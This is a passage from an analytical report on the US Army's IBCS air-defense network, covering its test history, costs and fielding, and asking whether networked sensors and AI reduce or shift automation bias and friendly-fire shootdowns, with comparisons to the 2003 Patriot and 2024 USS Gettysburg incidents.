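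Milestone C followed in November 2020, four years later than planned. In September 2021 the Army moved the program to a Pentagon procedure for software projects that allowed quarterly updates, and in December it awarded Northrop Grumman a production contract. By then the initial operational test, the last major trial before full-rate production, had begun but was not finished.

Cyber testing for this trial had begun in August 2021. DOT&E reported that the Army split the remaining testing into two phases in January 2022 because it knew of software deficiencies. Soldiers completed the first phase, which included two missile flight tests, from January through March. Testers found more deficiencies, and the program office changed the software. The second phase ran from August to October and included a third flight test.

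DOT&E planned to judge how well IBCS defended against attack using only second-phase data, and to judge its reliability using data from both phases. Leaving out first-phase data is fair when software has changed, because the old version's failures may no longer apply, but it left less evidence about the version that went forward for approval. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and three months is little time for them to appear.

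### What the approval covered

On 10 April 2023, LaPlante approved full-rate production. The Army could now buy IBCS in quantity and plan when each unit would get it.

The approval did not clear IBCS for use by every air defense unit. The program also received a conditional release that month, but only for one test battalion in the United States. Two years later, Army officials told GAO that this battalion could still operate only as a test unit at White Sands until further testing was complete.

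The approval also did not establish publicly that IBCS works well in soldiers' hands. DOT&E called the initial operational test "adequate", meaning only that it had produced enough data to support a judgment. That judgment is in a classified report from March 2023, which also covers how well soldiers could operate the system and whether their training was good enough. Those last two findings matter most for comparing IBCS with Patriot in 2003.

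In its public summary, DOT&E asked the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies described in the classified report and to demonstrate that the fixes worked, but it did not name the deficiencies. A year later, DOT&E repeated the request and left its evaluation unchanged.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon deems Army's Integrated Battle Command System ready for prime time* takes the approval as a sign that the test went "fairly well". This is reasonable, because LaPlante could see the classified findings and would have found it hard to approve a repeat of 2016. But an official can also approve a system with known faults if he expects the contractor to fix them or thinks waiting is riskier. So the approval is some evidence that IBCS had become much more reliable, but very little evidence about how often its operators would make the wrong decision.

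### Testing since the approval

The first complete set of production equipment arrived on 22 April 2024, a year after the approval, according to *US Army receives first, complete IBCS delivery* (Pierce, 2024). It came from the earlier low-rate batch. Much of the hardware in the new units had been upgraded, partly to replace obsolete components and correct known limitations. The units therefore differed slightly from the equipment soldiers had used in the 2022 trial, which gave the Army another reason to test again.

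By then the Army had started yearly campaigns at White Sands to test its air defense systems together. The first, in November 2023, was small. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* describes one new LTAMDS radar connected to one operations center and four simulated launchers, with three days of simulation and four days of tracking real aircraft without enemy interference. The scenarios were limited to what the new radar could already do. IBCS took part but had no test objectives of its own.

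The follow-on operational test of IBCS began in June 2025. It was meant to check the corrections and help the Army decide whether to release IBCS fully to regular Patriot battalions and send it to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), faults in the simulation tools again caused problems. They delayed the start of the test, and the program could not fix them all. Soldiers would have to repeat part of the test in early 2026, and DOT&E could not judge the system's effectiveness before then.

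On 2 October 2025, soldiers at White Sands used IBCS to shoot down two maneuvering cruise missile targets, each with the first interceptor. Pierce called this the "culmination" of the follow-on test, but DOT&E expected testing to continue into the first three months of 2026. The remaining part was the simulated battle. The Army cannot fly dozens of real missiles and friendly aircraft at a battalion at once, so it depends on simulation to find out how IBCS and its crews cope with a crowded sky. DOT&E planned to put its conclusions in another classified report.

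The Army has also been slow to test the full network that IBCS is meant to create. DOT&E had expected the 2026 campaign to be the first chance to connect several new radars and launchers to one IBCS network. Instead, the Army chose to test the new Sentinel A4 radar separately from the IFPC launcher it is supposed to support, so that the radar could meet its production date. In the radar's first test phase, in early 2025, the network was not set up as it would be in combat, and the launchers that would use the radar's data were absent. Testing each part alone can miss faults that appear when the parts share data, such as mismatched tracks.

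### What it has cost and who has it

In its 2021 budget, the Army expected to request $2.3 billion for IBCS for fiscal years 2021 through 2025. By the 2025 budget, the total had reached $3.2 billion, according to GAO. Funding for buying equipment stayed at about $1.8 billion, but development funding roughly tripled, from $460.5 million to $1.4 billion, because the program needed more testing than the Army had expected.

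In the same report, GAO examined seven Army air and missile defense efforts and found that none fully followed the practices of leading companies. It recommended shorter cycles of design and testing, and asked the Army to assess whether digital twins, virtual copies of a product that update with data from the real one, would be worth the money. The Defense Department agreed. Better models might help with the simulation faults that have affected IBCS tests since 2020, although the testers would still have to show that the models behave like the real equipment.

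US fielding has run behind some earlier plans. Hill once hoped to finish deliveries to a third battalion by July 2025, according to Defense Daily. In June 2025, officials told GAO they were on track to begin equipping active Patriot battalions that fiscal year and would equip two a year until they reached 16. At that pace, equipping all 16 would take eight years.

The Army meanwhile sped up deliveries overseas. The U.S. Army's *Center supports battle command system from lab to field* quotes a manager as saying that the faster schedule created a need for support experts with units abroad. Commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific had IBCS by July 2026, but in September Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* described it as still "being introduced to US forces". Neither Shephard nor Northrop Grumman says how many battalions have IBCS or whether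 the Army waited for the follow-on test results before sending it abroad.

Poland moved faster than the United States. The US approved Poland's purchase of IBCS in 2017 to run its new Patriot batteries, and by March 2023 Northrop Grumman was sending relays to Poland, the system's first customer, as Judson (2023) reported in *Northrop's battle command system for Poland primes production pump*. Poland declared its IBCS-equipped Patriot system fully operational in December 2025, before the US follow-on test was due to finish.

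The U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025) explains that Poland met milestones it had defined itself. The declaration shows that the Polish military considers the unit ready. That judgment carries some weight because Poland borders Ukraine and Russia's Kaliningrad region, but it does not replace an independent test with published results.

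IBCS has no publicly known combat record. In February 2026, Williams claimed that it was already having "strategic effects" in key theaters but described no engagement. Northrop Grumman's July 2026 release does not mention one either. The company would have good reason to advertise a successful intercept in combat, so there had probably been none by then, or none that it could discuss.

### What the flight tests measure

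Including the April 2026 firings, Northrop Grumman counts 34 successful flight tests in a row and 44 intercepts, according to WebWire. This is good evidence that IBCS can take data from different radars and guide an interceptor to a target. But if the tests were a random sample of real engagements, 34 straight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

Testers choose the targets and the date, and a crew on a missile range expects something to shoot at, so the flight tests are not a random sample. The most important decision in the 2003 shootdowns was whether to fire at all. To test that decision, testers would mix friendly aircraft with the targets, give some of the aircraft broken IFF or wrong labels, and count how often crews fired when they should have waited. They would also count the real missiles that crews let through, because a crew could avoid every friendly-fire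 error by never shooting.

Northrop Grumman claims in a release that the accuracy of IBCS data prevents fratricide, but its only evidence is the record of intercepts. The initial operational test came closer to the testing needed to support that claim, because it included long periods of tracking real aircraft as well as simulated battles. The test's results on how soldiers used the system are among the classified findings.

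The choice of soldiers also limits what the tests can show. The Army's designated IBCS test battalion, the 3rd Battalion of the 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, operated the system in both the 2023 campaign and the October 2025 firing. Its soldiers change over time, but the battalion has had years with the system and close contact with its builders. A Patriot battalion that has just received IBCS will have neither, and inexperience was one of the main weaknesses Hawley found in the crews of 2003.

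## Whether IBCS reduces automation bias or moves it

In 2007, Hawley listed "a follow-on AMD [air and missile defense] integrated battle command system" among the improvements he expected after the 2003 shootdowns. He wanted soldiers, not software, to make the final decision to fire, and he did not count simply accepting the software's recommendation as a decision. By 2017 he was less hopeful. He had concluded that people are very poor at supervising automated weapons, and he saw Patriot's development problems recurring in the programs for its successors.

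IBCS removes some causes of the 2003 shootdowns, but it also creates new ways for a mistake to look convincing.

### What a shared picture can fix

The battery that shot down the Tornado had one radar, no data link and probably about a minute to decide. With data from other radars, its crew might have seen that the object diving toward them was an aircraft on a long flight home from Iraq. In the F/A-18 case, if interference did create a false missile track on Patriot radars, a Sentinel radar covering the same airspace would probably have shown no missile.

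An earlier warning also gives the crew more time. Suppose a forward radar detects a jet 50 km farther out than the battery's own radar would. At 250 meters per second, the crew gains 200 seconds, enough to watch whether the track levels off or turns. For a ballistic missile at 1,500 meters per second, the same 50 km gives the crew only 33 seconds. The network therefore adds the most time for slower objects, including friendly aircraft.

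Accurate positions also help software tell two aircraft apart and match an IFF reply to the right one. But even a perfect track of a Tornado with a broken IFF doesn't show whose aircraft it is, so Northrop Grumman's claim that accurate data prevents fratricide is overstated.

### When a second radar is a second opinion

The earlier base-rate example produced 4.1 false alarms alongside nine real missiles. Now add a second check that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. If its errors are independent of the first check's, the expected number of false alarms falls to

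4.1 × 1/100 ≈ 0.04

If the second check makes the same error for the same reason, it confirms all 4.1, and the crew is more confident than before.

Most real pairs of sensors fall somewhere between. Let s be the share of false alarms that come from a cause common to both checks. The number left is

4.1 × (s + (1 − s)/100)

| Share with a common cause | False alarms left | Share of all alarms that are false |
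|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 19% |
| All | 4.1 | 31% |

If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, about 11 times as many false alarms get past both checks as would if the errors were fully independent. Improving the second check would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave 0.41 false alarms.

Where IBCS falls in this table depends on the fault. Interference in one radar, or a badly aligned antenna, should not affect the other radars. But a broken IFF transponder will not reply to any radar that queries it. Two Patriot radars with the same classification software would probably misclassify the same descending jet in the same way. And if IBCS classifies a track only after merging the radar data, it produces one classification, however many radars contributed.

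The Sentinel classifies objects before it sends its data, so IBCS receives at least some separate judgments. But the public test results do not show how often its sensors are wrong at the same time. There is good reason to expect IBCS to catch false tracks from a single radar, but much less reason to expect it to recognize a friendly aircraft that looks suspicious on every sensor.

A second check can also reject a real missile. In Bertuccelli's comparison, a missed ballistic missile causes 1,000 deaths and a mistaken launch causes 10. On those figures, removing 4.06 false alarms would save about 41 lives if each would have led to a shootdown. Rejecting all nine real missiles would cause 9,000 deaths, so the check would do more harm than good if it rejected more than about one real missile in 220.

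A disagreement between radars is a poor reason to cancel a ballistic missile engagement automatically. Alerting the crew is easier to justify, particularly when the supposed threat is an anti-radiation missile, because a mistaken delay would then usually kill fewer people.

### How the risk could move

The lieutenant in the Tornado case radioed other units to ask what they saw. That check could be less useful on IBCS, because other crews may be looking at the same composite track, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation. For an independent check, someone would have to look at the separate radar tracks that were combined into the composite, if the display can show them.

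A wrong label can also reach more weapons, because IBCS can offer the shot to any suitable launcher on the network. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, rightly warns that an error in an AI model would recur at every node running it, but it overstates the contrast with the single-battery failure of 2003. Patriot units in both Jordan and Iraq saw false missile tracks that year, so faults already recurred across separate batteries. With IBCS, one unit's error can spread to the others faster.

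Hawley argues that automation leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more components to monitor. An IBCS crew may have to judge the target and also notice that a relay has failed or that a distant radar's data is old.

The Army's earlier experience with networks suggests that this takes more training. Hawley cites a 2005 case study of the Stryker brigade, a networked ground unit, which concluded that such systems could hinder soldiers who were not proficient with them under stress. In 2006 the Army's test command found no indication that units could spare the time or people to train adequately on their digital command systems. Both findings are old and concern other systems, but IBCS operators need the same kind of skill.

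### Hawley's conditions for using automation

The first of Hawley's three conditions for using systems like Patriot prudently is that users accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. Users could learn the opposite from a long run of successful flight tests or from a network that usually works. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used more capable automation carried their trust over to other, potentially less capable systems. A crew trained with every radar connected might likewise trust the air picture too much after half the radars drop out.

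The second condition is expertise. Hawley wants crews to practice on "tough cases" that extend their understanding of the system, because soldiers who know only rote drills become as brittle as the software. The Defense Science Board had similarly called, after 2003, for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". IBCS could make such training easier by feeding simulated tracks into soldiers' real workstations, although faulty simulators have already delayed its tests.

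Hawley's third condition concerns development. He describes the usual Pentagon process as an "irreversible waterfall" in which officials fix the requirements, engineers build the system, and serious testing comes too late to change the design. He saw the same fault in the successor programs.

IBCS has since come closer to meeting this condition. Its procedure allows quarterly software updates, and in an interview with Judson (2024), *US Army's air defense modernization boss on missiles, machine learning*, Colonel William Parker, then head of the Army's air and missile defense team, described a roughly monthly review of priorities that included problems from the initial operational test. But he also warned of a "domino effect" if IBCS, the new LTAMDS radar or the IFPC launcher fell behind schedule. Tying three programs to one timetable leaves little room to reconsider a design. Frequent updates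 also force crews to keep relearning how the system fails.

None of this justifies manual control, because too little trust in the system could be as dangerous as too much during a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Hawley accepts that such an attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. If 30 missiles arrived over two minutes, a crew handling them one at a time would have four seconds for each.

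He wants crews to be able to influence an automated engagement without having to run all of it. For IBCS, that might mean allowing automatic fire against ballistic missiles in a defined area while requiring approval for anything that could be an aircraft. A rule like that would not have saved White's F/A-18, however, because Patriot was firing at a false ballistic missile track.

### Patriot, Aegis and the people who use them

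The Navy's Aegis system, like the Army's Patriot, can find, track and engage air threats automatically while a person supervises. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services organized themselves differently around similar technology. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training rewarded speed. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track and taught them that the equipment could fail.

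Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the two organizations, but their comparison also shows that the systems differ in design. Aegis crews can separately turn on automatic IFF queries in a chosen area, automatic identification, and automatic removal of suspected false tracks. They can have the system flag threats for manual engagement or fire automatically at those that meet set parameters. Patriot's modes are coarser, at least as Kahn and colleagues list them. The Navy's more skeptical approach may therefore come partly from equipment that lets crews choose which functions to automate.

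Skepticism about automation did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and expected an air attack, reported a descending military aircraft. Automation bias cannot explain that error, since the crew would have done better to trust Aegis.

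Evidence from two services and a few famous accidents cannot show which approach causes fewer mistakes, but an experiment can at least hold the task constant. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. They varied the difficulty of the task and what they told participants about the adviser's competence.

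People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course could leave them more prone to automation bias than no course. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. The result supports Hawley's case for deep training, but it can't be used to predict how often an IBCS crew would approve a bad shot.

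### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly aircraft. The USS *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of them. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

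The ship was far better connected than the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado, with both Link 16 and the Navy's track-sharing network, but the connections were unreliable. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shootdown, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's inquiry also recorded intermittent IFF faults, including a failure to match IFF replies with tracks from the sharing network. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working.

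Other sources of information were weak too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown".

The correct identification was available elsewhere in the strike group. Marine Corps Times reports that at about the time of the first launch, the group's military lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

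The inquiry blamed the *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer most heavily and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also faulted the crew for failing to voice concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025). The overreliance fits automation bias, but the cruiser had also operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members stepping in when a commander is making a mistake.

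The ship's network failed, so the case is arguably weak evidence about networks that work. With reliable IFF and Link 16, the ship would probably have recognized its own jets. But combat networks do fail, and this crew kept trusting theirs after it had failed. Navy officials told TWZ that they found the IFF fault "across the board", not just on this ship. Such a common cause of failure makes extra sensors less useful. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

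The *Gettysburg* shootdown shows that networking does not always prevent fratricide. Networking may still make fratricide rarer when crews can see which parts of the network have failed and someone has the time and authority to stop a shot.

Two friendly-fire cases from 2026 add little evidence about ground-based air defense. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and ground defenses were at first among the suspected causes. Later reporting pointed to missiles from a Kuwaiti F/A-18, though US Central Command had not publicly confirmed this, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. On 4 December, a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East. The military attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026).

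### More AI and the rule on human judgment

Shephard reported in September 2026 that Northrop Grumman wants to improve the AI in IBCS. The coverage links this work to the name Raid Hunter. The company has also worked on a smaller, more mobile version of the network called IBCS Adaptive Framework.

How much AI changes the risk of fratricide depends on which step it takes over. If it recommends which launcher should engage which incoming drone, a mistake may waste an interceptor or let a drone through. But an AI that identifies targets can label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the soldier who approves the shot may never question the label.

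An article in Small Wars Journal proposes displays that show when each sensor last updated, which sources contributed to an identification and how uncertain the model is. Showing update times might have helped the crew of the *Gettysburg*, who did not know what had stopped working. The article also recommends exercises in which the AI gives plausible but wrong advice, and clear authority for commanders to switch it off. These proposals are sensible, but the article reports no trial of them, and a crew with ten seconds to act may not read an uncertainty estimate.

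The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires a special senior review of autonomous weapons, but exempts certain supervised defenses against sudden or saturation attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that exemption when it protects a base.

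Air defense had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined it and that it had little effect on how the Army built or used its systems. Officials could treat the requirement as met if "a warm body" was at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a soldier has to press the button.
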